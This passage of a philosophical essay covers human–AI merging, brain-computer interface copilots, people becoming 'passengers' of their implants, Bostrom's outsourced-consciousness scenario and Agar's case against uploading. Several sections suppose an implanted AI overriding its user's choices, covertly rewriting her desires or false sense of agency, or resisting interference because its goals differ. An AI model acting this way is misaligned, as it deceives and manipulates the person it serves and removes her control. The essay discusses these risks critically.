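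OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a related argument in 2017. According to *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026), he wrote that people could either merge successfully or be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. (A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system.) Torres asks who would own the computers. Ownership matters for control as well as fairness, since a company that owned the AI part of Ruth's mind could presumably change it without asking her.

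The neurologist Steven Novella describes a gentler process in *The Future of the Mind* (2025). He thinks each hemisphere can be conscious by itself, and that the two seem like one mind because they are so well connected. A third, silicon hemisphere could join them in the same way. After many years it "would become you". If it were powerful enough and had its own connections to the body, you might not notice when the biological hemispheres died.

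If the silicon hemisphere had no experiences, which Novella admits is possible, Ruth wouldn't notice the death of her biological hemispheres because nobody would be left to notice anything. It's also unclear from his account which part of her would be in control before then. For Ruth to lose her biological hemispheres without missing them, the silicon one would first have to be able to do everything they did. They could still be making her decisions at that point, just as a pilot can be flying a plane that the co-pilot is able to land, but it might be hard to tell from her behaviour whether they were.

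niplav doubts that merging is more than a faster way of using a computer. Suppose a job takes Ruth 100 hours. She needs 10 of them to decide what she wants and check the result, and an AI could do the other 90. If an implant makes her b times faster and the AI works k times faster than she did, the job takes

T = 10/b + 90/k

hours. With k = 1,000 and no implant, that is about 10.1 hours. An implant that doubles her speed cuts it to about 5.1. If the AI then becomes another thousand times faster, the job still takes 5 hours, nearly all of it Ruth's. An AI working without her could do the whole job in under a second. The implant helps by a fixed factor, as niplav argues, while AI keeps improving.

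A faster connection also lets Ruth tell the AI more, but gives it no reason to do what she says. niplav points out that an AI with goals different from hers would have a reason to stop her interfering, and that an implant able to write to her brain might give it a way to do so. Musk's comparison with the limbic system doesn't remove this worry, because the cortex and the limbic system evolved together and neither can survive without the other, while an AI in a data centre would keep running if Ruth died.

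### What implants do in 2026

The most advanced implants in daily use help people do what they have already decided to do. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark et al., 2026) describes a 45-year-old man with ALS, which has paralysed him and made his speech very hard to understand. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. Over nearly two years, he used the implant at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present, and he kept a full-time job.

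When he tries to speak, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sounds he is attempting. A language model then works out the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000. He communicates at an average of 56 words a minute. In tests where he repeated sentences from a screen, the newest version got more than 99% of the words right.

His own conversations were harder to decode. He rated 53% of his sentences as entirely correct, corrected another 13% himself and called 26% mostly correct, including "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". A language model is more likely to produce common word sequences, so some mistakes will look like good sentences. He can catch them because he knows what he meant to say and can see the words on the screen.

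His figures also allow a rough check of Musk's argument. On the days he used the implant, he produced about 4,400 words a day. At ten bits a word, a generous estimate, that is about half a bit per second over 24 hours. While he is speaking, 56 words a minute comes to about nine bits per second, so the daily average is low mainly because he isn't speaking most of the time. For people who can already talk, a faster connection would help only if they had more to say. John Donoghue, a scientist who co-founded the BrainGate implant trials, told Regalado that the brain evolved to send and receive information at its own speed, and that podcasts don't work very well at four times normal speed.

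Other implants decode attempted movement. *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control* describes a paralysed person who steered a virtual drone around an obstacle course by trying to move his fingers. As with the speech implant, the person decided what to do.

### Who moved the block?

Engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) have let an AI system share control with the user. *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with three healthy people and a man whose legs were completely paralysed, all wearing caps that recorded electrical activity through the scalp. The paralysed man steered by trying to move his left leg, his right leg or both, or by keeping still, and the healthy participants used their hands and feet. According to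 *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), the published version of the study, the team tried two more people with paralysed legs but didn't continue because it couldn't decode their signals well enough.

In one task, participants had to move a cursor to one of eight targets and hold it there for half a second. The copilot received the cursor's path and the decoded movements, but not the raw brain signals. It estimated how likely each target was to be the goal and pulled the cursor towards the more likely ones, as if the targets were electric charges. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a later review, reports that the copilot made healthy participants 2.1 times as fast at hitting targets and the paralysed man 3.9 times as fast.

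Most of the improvement came at the end of the movement. The copilot cut the median time needed to settle on a target from 4.74 seconds to 0.05, but it didn't significantly shorten the time needed to reach the target.

In the other task, participants steered a robotic arm to move four coloured blocks onto four crosses. The copilot picked up a block whenever the arm came within 2.54 centimetres of it, and likewise put it down near a cross. The paralysed man took about six and a half minutes, according to UCLA Samueli Newsroom's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), and 93% of his blocks ended up in the right place. In a simpler test with one block at a time, he failed all 32 attempts without the copilot and succeeded in 10 of 32 with it.

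The experimenters told participants which block to move and where to put it. The participants chose the direction, and the copilot decided when to close the gripper. On some early trials, the copilot also used a formula to choose between nearby blocks and crosses. It once picked up the wrong block, and it twice failed to put a block down where the man had steered it.

This help clearly gave the man more control over the world. But because the experimenters set the goals, the study couldn't show what a copilot would do with an unusual choice of his own. Suppose a copilot detects a glass of water and a bag of crisps, and has learned that Ruth wants water 95% of the time. Today she wants crisps, but her decoded signal is noisy and favours them only five to one. A copilot that correctly combined this signal with her usual preference would calculate the odds of crisps as (0.05/0.95) × 5, a probability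 of about 21%, and bring her the water. If a better implant gave a signal that favoured crisps a hundred to one, the probability would be about 84% and the copilot would bring her the crisps.

So Musk is partly right that a better connection protects a person's will, since the AI then needs to rely less on what she usually wants. But the better the AI's predictions are, the stronger her signal has to be to override them. Lee and colleagues themselves warn that shared control may reduce a user's autonomy and cause frustration.

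### How a person becomes a passenger

A *passenger* is a person who is still conscious but no longer determines what the combined human and AI system thinks or does. People already fear something like this. Regalado cites a 2016 Pew poll in which 69% of Americans were worried about brain chips that would improve concentration or thinking. He reports that their opposition was strongly related to fear of losing human control.

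A useful test is whether the system would have acted differently if the person had decided differently. For example, if Ruth's implant sends her sister a letter of apology after a quarrel, would it still have sent the letter if Ruth had decided not to apologize?

The AI might have written the letter after predicting how Ruth's sister would react to thousands of drafts, and Ruth only agreed to send it. She could have stopped the letter by refusing, but all she contributed was her approval of a plan she didn't understand.

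The AI might instead have stimulated her brain until she wanted to apologise. She would then pass the test, because the letter depends on what she wants, even though the AI made her want it.

Or the AI might have sent the letter regardless of what she decided, while making her feel that it was her own idea. This time she fails the test, although she would insist she had passed it. Searle's patient, by contrast, knows that something is wrong, because she hears her own voice say things she doesn't mean.

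### Chess teams

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that people won't merge with AI by default. Surgeons could already implant swords and guns in people's arms, but nobody wants them to. He thinks a calculator in your head isn't much better than one in your hand, and that truly merging with AI would mean rewiring so much of your brain that it might no longer be yours.

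Alexander also thinks that a human and AI together would soon do worse than an AI alone, because this is what happened in chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. For about ten years afterwards, a strong player working with a chess program could beat a program playing alone. In 2005, two American amateurs using three computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. But programs kept improving, and he writes that now "the human no longer adds anything".

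A person can become a hindrance as the AI gets better. Suppose a player overrules the program ten times in a game. If six of those changes are improvements and four are mistakes of about the same size, he helps. If the program gets so good that only one of the ten is an improvement, he should stop overruling it, even though he still can. Ruth could end up in the same position with her letters, money and medical treatment without anyone taking control from her by force.

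One reply is that people could keep setting goals without doing the work. In chess, the rules fix the goal, so the human partner could contribute only moves. Ruth doesn't have to be better than an AI at writing letters to have a say in whether she makes peace with her sister. Someone who only sets goals is like a taxi passenger, who doesn't drive but does choose the destination, and so isn't a passenger in the sense used here. *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities* describes systems that let paralysed people choose between controlling a robot directly and only giving it a goal. Giving it only a goal takes much less effort and can be just as accurate.

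This reply works well for a goal like getting a drink of water, since Ruth can easily see whether she has one, but less well for "look after my children", which leaves thousands of choices to the AI. The Conversation raises the possibility that machines will make medical decisions that no team of people could understand. Ruth could tell such a machine to keep her healthy, but she might not be able to check whether it was sacrificing her memory to protect her heart.

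Alexander's argument also suggests that human passengers might be rare, because companies would have little reason to include people who added nothing. Competition might still push people to hand over more of their thinking without any implant. A person who merged for her own sake might also want to stay connected after she stopped being useful.

### When the AI shapes what a person wants

Brain stimulation can change what people like. In 2014, Mariska Mantione, Martijn Figee and Damiaan Denys described a 59-year-old man whose doctors had implanted electrodes to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. He had never been a particular fan of Johnny Cash, but during treatment he began listening to him constantly. When the batteries ran down, he went back to his old favourites. Nobody had intended this effect, and an AI that monitored his reactions and adjusted the current could presumably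 change his tastes more.

Animal experiments have gone further. The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste told Regalado that his laboratory had used a laser to make mice see things that weren't there, and that it could "run them like puppets".

AI can also influence people without touching their brains. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues reported an experiment in which about 1,500 people wrote about whether social media was good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Those people were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a later survey moved in the same direction.

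Researchers at the MIT Media Lab have tried to study the risk with a simulation. *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* describes an "AI-Symbiont", an imaginary system that reads a person's brain activity and changes it. Since nobody can ethically build one, the researchers used a language model in place of the person. Their code's documentation, *Simulating neural Integration*, explains how it works:

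1. They gave the model contrasting instructions, such as to deceive or to be honest, and recorded its internal activity under each. The average difference between the two is a direction, v, that corresponds to deception.
2. They gave the model 20 roles to play, ten deceptive and ten honest.
3. While it was answering, they changed its activity h at one of its middle layers to h + αv, with α set to 3 or −3. This pushed the model either further into its role or away from it.
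4. Another AI model, Claude, rated the answers from 1 to 7.

Pushing the model against its role worsened its performance more than pushing it toward its role improved it. The researchers suggest that the risks of badly aimed brain stimulation may considerably outweigh the benefits of well-aimed stimulation.

This is very weak evidence about brains. The model, Llama-3.2-3B, is small, and the published test used a single trait. The scoring alone could also produce a difference like this. If a model already scores 6 out of 7 for playing its role, help can raise its score by only 1 point, while interference can lower it by 5. The simulation illustrates how a system could change someone's behaviour from the inside without giving her instructions, but it can't show whether a person would notice.

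Ruth's wants have always had causes she didn't choose, including her parents and advertisements, so a want can be hers even if something else produced it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that what matters is whether a person wants to have the desires she acts on. On this view, a smoker who wishes he had no craving is less free than one who is happy to smoke. But an AI that could make Ruth want to apologise might also make her glad that she wanted to. It would help to know whether she agreed to the change beforehand and could still undo it. The man with the electrodes had agreed to treatment for his disorder, but not to acquiring a liking for Johnny Cash's music.

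### A jewel that learns to be someone

*Extended Creativity* (2025) describes a hypothetical composer called Sofia, whose brain is connected to an AI that turns the music she imagines into finished pieces. She experiences the AI as an extension of her own creativity rather than as a collaborator. She might feel the same whether the AI added a few notes or wrote almost everything.

Greg Egan's short story "Learning to Be Me" (1990) shows how misleading such a feeling could be. Everyone in the story has a small computer in their skull, called a jewel, which receives the same sensory information as the brain. A device called the teacher compares the jewel's thoughts with the brain's and corrects the jewel whenever they differ. When people are adults, surgeons remove the brain and connect the jewel to the body in its place.

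The narrator is nervous about the operation. One day he finds that his body is moving and talking without him. He works out that he is the jewel, not the man's brain as the reader has probably assumed. The teacher has stopped correcting him, so his thoughts no longer match those of the brain, which still controls the body. The brain knows nothing about this and goes ahead with the operation. After the surgeons remove the brain, the jewel takes over, and nobody else realises that anything went wrong.

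So the passenger in the story is the machine, and the human being is in control until he dies. Egan also assumes that a jewel can be conscious, which many theories deny. But the most worrying part for someone like Sofia is that, for years before the fault, the jewel felt in control even though it had never moved anything. Whenever the man decided to raise his arm, the jewel made the same decision and saw the arm go up, so it didn't discover its lack of control until it wanted something different.

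### Feeling like the author

The *sense of agency* is the feeling that you are causing your own actions. One common explanation is that the brain predicts what an action will look and feel like, then compares the prediction with what happens. If the two match closely, the action feels like yours. This usually works because other people's movements rarely match your predictions. But if an AI correctly predicted what Ruth expected to do and acted first, the match would be just as good.

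Experiments during brain surgery suggest that the feeling of intending a movement and the movement itself can occur separately. In 2009, Michel Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the brains of seven awake patients. Stimulating the parietal cortex made patients want to move, and a stronger current made them believe they had moved, although their muscles had stayed inactive. Stimulating the premotor cortex made patients move without knowing it, and they denied having moved. An implant might in principle combine the two effects, producing both an action and the feeling of having intended it.

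People can also be uncertain about their part in an ordinary action. In 1999, Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley had two people move a cursor together over pictures of small objects. One was secretly working for the experimenters and sometimes forced the cursor to stop on a particular object, such as a swan. The other heard the word "swan" through headphones. If she heard it a few seconds before the stop, she was more likely to say she had meant to stop there than if she heard it half a minute before or just afterwards. The effect was modest, and people didn't become certain they had chosen the swan. An implant that could put the thought into Ruth's mind might be more convincing than a word heard through headphones.

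In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give people the photograph of the face they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps, and often gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Ruth might similarly give a sincere explanation of why she had apologised to her sister. But people may not care much which of two strangers is more attractive, and they would be more likely to notice a swap if the choice mattered to them.

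There is also evidence that people notice when a machine takes over. In 2012, David Coyle and colleagues had a computer help people hit targets with a mouse. They measured sense of agency indirectly, by asking people to judge how close in time an action and its result were. By this measure, people kept their sense of agency with mild help but lost some of it when the computer did more. In 2022, Andrea Serino and colleagues studied a paralysed man whose implant moved his own hand through electrical stimulation. They sometimes made the hand perform a movement he hadn't intended. His sense of control depended on whether the movement matched his intention, and his motor cortex responded to the mismatch.

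This is some comfort to Ruth, because she would probably notice a clumsy AI. But these experiments relied on help or a mismatch that people could notice. A skilful AI would cause fewer mismatches, and an AI that could write to her brain might adjust her expectations to fit what it was going to do. She would then feel in control whether or not she was, as the jewel did before the fault.

### Why a passenger is not a zombie

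Philosophers' zombies feel nothing, whereas a passenger can taste her coffee and be frightened. If Ruth has a living brain and an AI implant, doctors might correctly find that she is conscious by using a measure of brain complexity designed for unresponsive patients, but they couldn't use it to tell whether she was deciding anything.

Control is easier to test than consciousness, at least in principle, because doctors could check whether Ruth was a passenger but have no comparable way to reveal a zombie. They could ask her to make a choice, record it from her living brain before the AI could influence it, and see whether her behaviour followed. They could also switch the implant off and ask her about the letter to her sister. If she said that she had tried to stop it, that would be strong evidence that she had been a passenger.

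But Ruth might have come to depend on the implant to speak, in which case switching it off would silence her. The AI might also have shaped her wants or given her false memories of deciding, and she might then sincerely say that everything was fine. The test would work best for a passenger who knew what was happening to her.

Someone in that position could suffer for decades without being able to ask for help, while her family heard her say that she was happy. People who think severe suffering can make a life worse than no life at all may prefer to become zombies, because although they would lose everything, nobody would be left inside to suffer.

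People who have lost almost all control of their bodies often judge their lives less harshly than outsiders expect. In 2011, Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues surveyed people with locked-in syndrome, who are fully conscious but can usually move only their eyes. Of the 65 who answered, 47 said they were happy and 18 said they were unhappy. Happier patients may have been more likely to reply. The respondents could communicate, choose what to think about and refuse things, and an aware passenger might be unable to do any of these.

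A passenger who felt that she was choosing everything she did might enjoy her life, so she would be better off than a zombie if pleasant experiences are what matter. But in 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people would refuse to plug into a hypothetical machine that could give them any experiences they liked, because they want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. If Ruth agrees with him, she would have lost something important even if she never found out, because the AI would have made up with her sister while she only enjoyed the experience of doing it.

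## Outsourcing thought until no one is conscious

Ruth can decide how much of her thinking to hand over to machines, but keeping it puts her at a greater disadvantage if everyone she competes with hands over theirs. Schneider told Horgan that she worries people will feel pressured to get brain implants to stay competitive at work or in college. Nick Bostrom has described how this pressure, if it never let up, could eventually leave nobody conscious, even though everyone's purchases were sensible.

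### Bostrom's scenario

In his 2004 paper "The Future of Human Evolution", Bostrom imagined a society of uploads. Suppose that uploading works perfectly and every upload is as conscious as Ruth is now. Engineers then learn to isolate modules, the parts of a mind that do particular jobs, and connect them to parts of other minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more.

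An upload who has to do her accounts finds it cheaper to rent an arithmetic module than to maintain the skill herself. Later she hires a language module to put her thoughts into words, and then an executive module that examines her goals and manages her life to fulfil them. Some uploads prefer to do their own thinking, much as some people like to grow their own vegetables, but they are less efficient and lose out over time.

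Bostrom returned to the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group guide to the book, he thought artificial minds might outsource so much of their thinking that they became less and less distinct as individuals. They might also stop being conscious if consciousness wasn't the most effective way to earn wages. Scott Alexander's *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014) quotes Bostrom describing the result as "A Disneyland with no children," a society of economic miracles with nobody there to benefit.

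People buy the modules because they work differently from the brain parts they replace, so even someone who is certain that a perfect silicon copy of Ruth would be conscious can fear this scenario.

People with ordinary brains have started to outsource thought too. *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) argues that AI systems that work closely with people could become part of their minds. It claims only that mental functions move, not that consciousness does, and notes that the person's biological thinking continues throughout. That is reassuring about any one person, since Ruth keeps her visual cortex when she rents an arithmetic module. Experience would disappear among biological people only if they also replaced the tissue that supports it, or if those who kept that tissue died out.

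Bostrom's outcome depends on four assumptions:

1. Engineers can divide a mind into modules that other minds can use.
2. For every job that conscious thinking does, some unconscious process does it at least as well for less.
3. People who refuse to outsource lose so much that they give in or disappear.
4. Nobody can tell when experience has gone.

### Buying a mind in parts

Bostrom himself raised an objection to the first assumption. A mathematics module might work well only with a language module made to fit it, and both might have to fit the executive module. Bundles about the size of a human mind would then be the most efficient. He saw no strong reason to expect this, because human minds may be the best design only for something made of neurons. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) lists designing new mental modules and transferring skills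 among the advantages that digital minds would have over us.

An evolved brain may be harder to take apart than an engineered mind. In ForeCast's interview *Consciousness and Competition*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains that when a system develops gradually around a component, the rest of the system comes to depend on even the component's incidental properties. He doubts, for instance, that anyone could replace every molecule of ATP in a brain with another fuel without changing anything else. This makes it less likely that Ruth's own mind could become a set of standard parts. But she could stop using her brain's capacity for arithmetic without removing it, and she might have to compete with artificial minds that were modular from the start.

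### Whether consciousness would earn its keep

In *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (Nautilus, 2020), Schneider gives the main argument for the second assumption. In people, consciousness goes with learning new things that need attention. An experienced driver barely attends to a familiar road, and a superintelligence, already an expert in everything, might never need to attend to anything. Conscious attention is also slow. According to Schneider and Mandik's *How Philosophy of Mind Can Shape the Future* (2018), it handles things one at a time and can hold only about seven chunks of information. Schneider adds that companies might avoid building conscious machines because customers could accuse them of slavery.

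The limit of seven things we can attend to at once may come from the brain rather than from consciousness. A system that could attend to 7,000 things at once might be more conscious than we are. Companies that wanted to avoid making conscious workers would first need to know how to avoid it.

Schwitzgebel answers Schneider in *Is Most of the Intelligence in the Universe Non-Conscious AI?* (2016). He argues that a superintelligence with superintelligent rivals would always face new problems, because it would have to outthink minds as clever as its own. Any complex mind also has to share information widely among its parts, or "its left hand wouldn't know what its right hand is doing." Many theories associate consciousness with novel problems and wide sharing of information, so he is hopeful that large AI systems would be conscious. A commenter who builds AI systems replied that the code for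 sharing information looks much like the code for recognising objects, and that he saw nothing in it that would produce experience. Schwitzgebel agreed that such sharing isn't sufficient for consciousness in every system.

Others go further than Schwitzgebel. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter writes that he is confident any sufficiently high intelligence is conscious, whatever it runs on. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, found that most thought conscious computers were possible in principle, and some gave a similar reason. If they are right, a mind couldn't become more efficient by dropping consciousness, because any process that did the same work would also produce it. On integrated information theory or Seth's view, however, a computer could feel nothing no matter how widely it shared information.

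Competition may not preserve consciousness, even though evolution, which is also competitive, produced it. Experience may have been the most efficient solution only for animals with neurons. In Carlsmith's analogy, a small fish gives rise to a middle-sized fish, which could in turn give rise to a big fish that would eat it. The middle-sized fish can be glad that the process got as far as it did and still want it to stop. Consciousness could be very useful and still disappear if something more efficient did the same work, as horses disappeared from city streets.

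Even if flexible minds have to be conscious, that might not save many people. Suppose a million uploads all hire their executive modules from the same ten suppliers, and only those modules need to be conscious. There could then be as few as ten conscious minds where there had been a million, and Ruth and her neighbours might not have survived.

### What happens to those who refuse

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who outsource everything get 5% richer each year and people who abstain get 4% richer. If the abstainers start with 99% of all wealth, then after t years the ratio of their wealth to the outsourcers' is

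99 × (1.04/1.05)^t

The two groups hold equal shares of the world's wealth after about 480 years, and the abstainers' share falls to 1% after another 480, though they are far richer than when they started. A smaller share doesn't force people to give up consciousness as long as they can still afford what they need.

Bostrom's scenario is harsher because uploads can copy themselves cheaply. Whenever wages rise above the cost of running a mind, making more copies is profitable, and the extra copies push wages back down. If an efficient unconscious worker costs 100 a day to run and wages settle at 100, a conscious worker who costs 101 can't pay for the computing time she needs to survive.

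Outsourcing thought is fatal only to minds that live on wages, though. *Superintelligence 18* suggests that biological humans would do quite well if they owned some capital, kept others from taking it, and didn't multiply too fast. In the 2025 *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith distinguishes between work, the values that direct it, and whatever those values are meant to protect. Parents who hire a security guard for their children don't need the children to be good at guarding. Unconscious machines could likewise do all the work for the benefit of conscious people. Bostrom told Coda Story that a Disneyland run entirely by machines would still need children to enjoy it.

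This seems the most likely way for Ruth to avoid the choice, but she would have to keep her property for as long as the competition lasted. Carlsmith worries about rivals who want growth for its own sake, whom he calls "locusts", a label he later regretted. They might burn a galaxy's resources to reach the next one 1% faster, and anyone who kept part of the galaxy as a home for conscious beings would fall behind them. He compares consciousness under this pressure to holidays at a very demanding company, which gives workers only as much time off as improves their work and would prefer workers who need none.

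Robin Hanson, an economist who has studied what a society of uploads would be like, is less gloomy about such futures. In a passage that *Superintelligence 18* quotes, he compares people who reject their strange descendants to parents who disown a child, and advises them to look closely at those descendants' lives first. Alexander disagrees because he thinks fierce competition among minds that can edit themselves would remove love, art and everything else that doesn't help them compete. Hanson's advice is sensible if the descendants are conscious, but they would not be if Bostrom is right.

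### Whether people could agree to stop

If everyone would be worse off at the end of the race, everyone has a reason to agree not to run it. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about races of this kind, such as an arms race in which both countries would rather spend the money on something else. He expects better technology to make it easier for people to bargain and keep their promises.

Outsourcing would be harder to control than missiles, because inspectors can count missiles but nobody has a reliable test for whether a rival's workforce is conscious. This is the main reason the fourth assumption matters. Competition could push people to outsource even if they knew exactly what they were losing, but without that knowledge they can't tell when to stop or whether anyone is cheating. Some people would also see no loss to prevent, because they believed the modules were conscious or didn't care whether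 they were. Carlsmith thinks that an agreement is little use against competitors who like the outcome, and that others would have to stop such a group from forming or becoming powerful.

Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, argued that spare resources, physical limits and coordination have so far kept competition from destroying everything else people value, and that technology will weaken all three. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that he seems to assume people are completely selfish, and that the prospects improve if they are only 95% selfish. A little goodwill might well keep people from breaking promises for profit, but it would do less for an upload that earns 100 a day and whose conscious thinking costs 101.

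Lasting limits might need what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making body strong enough to prevent any challenge to it. One commenter on *Superintelligence 18* thought that limits on copying would probably require one, and Bostrom suggested in 2004 that only a singleton could control where evolution was heading. A singleton could be a tyranny. Carlsmith finds the necessary restrictions disturbing and worries that they would stop moral progress as well as harmful competition. But he points out that economies already allow competition while forbidding some forms of it, such as violence.

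### Listening to the people who have converted

People who hadn't yet replaced or outsourced much of their thinking would naturally ask others who had done so how they felt. Suppose a thousand of Ruth's acquaintances tell her that they feel wonderful and earn twice as much as before. If each would say so whether or not they felt anything, a thousand reports are no better evidence of experience than one. Most people would probably still find the reports very persuasive.

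Suppliers would also withdraw any module whose customers complained of feeling numb, so after a few years most modules still on sale would be ones whose users were enthusiastic about them. In his draft book *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel predicts that people will have to decide how to treat AI systems that claim to be conscious before they have adequate grounds for deciding.

Bekkers and Ciaunica warn of the "social zombie", a machine that replaces a conscious companion while real people neglect their lives. They are sure such a machine feels nothing because their theory rules it out. If the theory is wrong, people who refused to believe the converts would be ignoring thousands of conscious beings and might be making themselves poorer for no reason.

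Reports of feelings might eventually stop too, since competition would remove them if they earned nothing. The surviving systems would then discuss only prices and deliveries. The absence of such reports would be some evidence that experience had gone, but there might be no one conscious left to draw that conclusion.

### What a society without experience is worth

Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that losing consciousness forever would feel like a loss, "maybe a total loss". The usual reason is that things can go well or badly only for someone who can experience them. A hospital is good because it relieves pain and lets people get on with their lives. In Bostrom's society, machines might build superb hospitals in which nobody had ever felt ill or been glad to recover. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that, on reflection, even beauty and knowledge don't seem good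 without some relation to a conscious being.

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore replied to Sidgwick by asking readers to imagine two worlds that nobody would ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth. He thought it was better for the beautiful one to exist. Someone who agrees could also think that a planet where unconscious machines have worked out the laws of physics and built great cities is better than a planet of bare rock. But Moore conceded later in the book that beauty nobody is conscious of may have negligible value compared with the enjoyment of beauty. On his view, then, Bostrom's society might have only slight value.

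Perfectionists, such as the philosopher Thomas Hurka, hold that knowledge and achievement are good in themselves, not just because they bring pleasure. This partly supports the idea that an unconscious civilisation could be valuable. A mathematician's proof may be worth having even if she was miserable while working on it. However, she was conscious of what she was doing, and calling the proof an achievement if nobody had ever understood it as she did is a further step. If unconscious systems can have goals that matter, one could take that step and say that things go well for them when they succeed. Illusionists have a different reason to resist the word "unconscious", since they think that what matters in people was never a private inner quality.

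On such a view, how much would be left depends on what competition preserved. Alexander points out that a machine with almost any goal will have reason to study physics, whereas music may depend on quirks of the human brain. Carlsmith expects the winners of a fierce competition to have a sophisticated understanding of the universe and very complicated technology, but he doesn't find that very comforting by itself. He would want to know whether the minds in charge had any moral importance of their own.

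A world without experience also contains no suffering. Bostrom considered futures in which employers copy conscious workers, use them for a short job and switch them off. If those workers were miserable, an empty world would be better than theirs, even if it had no value. But it would be much worse than a world in which Ruth's grandchildren enjoyed their lives, and it might be permanent. Schneider hopes that a benevolent species might deliberately create machines that feel, but nobody would be paid to do that in an economy that had dropped everything unprofitable.

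## Searle's Wager: the case against betting on survival

If uploading ever goes on sale, the first customers will have to decide before anyone can tell them whether uploads are conscious. Agar wrote his argument for these customers. He argues that a person who isn't sure whether uploads are conscious should refuse, even if she thinks they probably are. He doesn't try to settle whether computers can be conscious.

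Ruth is a difficult first case because her neurons are dying, so she has less to lose than most people. Suppose her sister Joan is healthy, and a company offers to scan Joan's brain, destroy it and run her mind on a computer.

### The four outcomes

Agar reduces this choice to four outcomes. Kurzweil represents the view that the upload would be conscious and would be Joan. Searle, who denied that running a program is enough for thought, represents the view that the upload would experience nothing.

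| | Kurzweil is right | Searle is right |
|---|---|---|
| **Joan refuses** | A: She lives, with any enhancements that leave her brain intact, but misses the greater ones | B: She lives, with the same enhancements, and escapes death |
| **Joan uploads and the company destroys her brain** | C: She lives longer, free of disease and far more intelligent | D: She is dead, and a machine without experience has replaced her |

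His argument has four premises:

1. Reasonable people disagree about whether computers can be conscious, so the chance that Searle is right is well above zero.
2. If Searle is right, uploading kills Joan.
3. Death would cost her a great deal, because she could otherwise expect a long and healthy life.
4. A successful upload would not be much better for her than that life, and might be worse.

The third premise depends on medicine that doesn't exist yet. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey expects people to reach "longevity escape velocity", when new treatments add years to their lives faster than the years pass. They could still die in accidents. Gustafsson and Kosonen, in *Prudential Longtermism*, start from the death rate of Americans aged 30, which was about 0.13% in 2019. Someone whose risk of death stayed at that level forever would live another 1/0.0013, or about 770, years on average.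 Without such treatments, a 30-year-old American could expect about 50. So Joan would lose much more from a failed upload than a healthy person would today.

For the fourth premise, Agar compares two lottery tickets. One gives a one-in-ten chance of $1 million and the other a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million. Both are worth $100,000 on average, but most people prefer the first, because a million dollars already buys many of the things they want. Joan could stay well, play better bridge and learn languages easily, as she wants to, with her own brain. She has few desires that only a vastly more powerful mind could satisfy. Agar also suspects that such a mind might stop caring about what she cares about now. He thinks most parents would be as horrified to learn they would stop caring about their children as to learn they would be unable to protect them.

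### Why the probabilities matter

Agar modelled his argument on Pascal's Wager. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is prudent to believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist, since belief takes only some time and trouble and might bring an eternity in paradise. An infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so Pascal didn't need to know how likely God was to exist. But Joan has nothing infinite to win or lose, so she could ignore the possibility that Searle was right if its probability were only one in a billion.

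The philosopher John Danaher discussed the argument in several blog posts. Danaher (2011), in *Should we Upload Our Minds?*, sets it out as a sum and points out that nobody has figures to put into it. One can still work out what the figures would have to be. Let *p* be the chance that Joan survives as a conscious upload, *a* the value to her of staying biological, and *c* the value of a successful upload. Death counts as zero. If she refuses, she gets *a* whoever is right. If she uploads, the expected value is

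*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *pc*

Uploading is therefore the better bet when *c* is greater than *a*/*p*. Agar imagines someone who is 80% confident that Kurzweil is right. For her, a successful upload need only be more than 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as good as staying biological. At 50% confidence it would have to be more than twice as good, and at 20%, more than five times as good.

A 20% risk of death alone does not make uploading irrational. If Joan thought a successful upload would be twice as good as her biological life, uploading would have an expected value of 1.6*a*, compared with *a* for staying biological. Agar's conclusion depends on his fourth premise, that a successful upload would not be much better than biological life.

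Danaher found that Agar's two claims about value, in premises 3 and 4, favoured refusing for some figures, but couldn't prove that they always would. They don't always favour refusing, because if *c* is 1.1*a* and Joan is 95% sure of surviving, uploading is worth 1.045*a*. That is slightly more than refusing is worth, even though death would be a disaster and success only a small improvement. Any doubt at all is enough to justify refusing only if *c* is no greater than *a*, which Agar suspects but doesn't assert.

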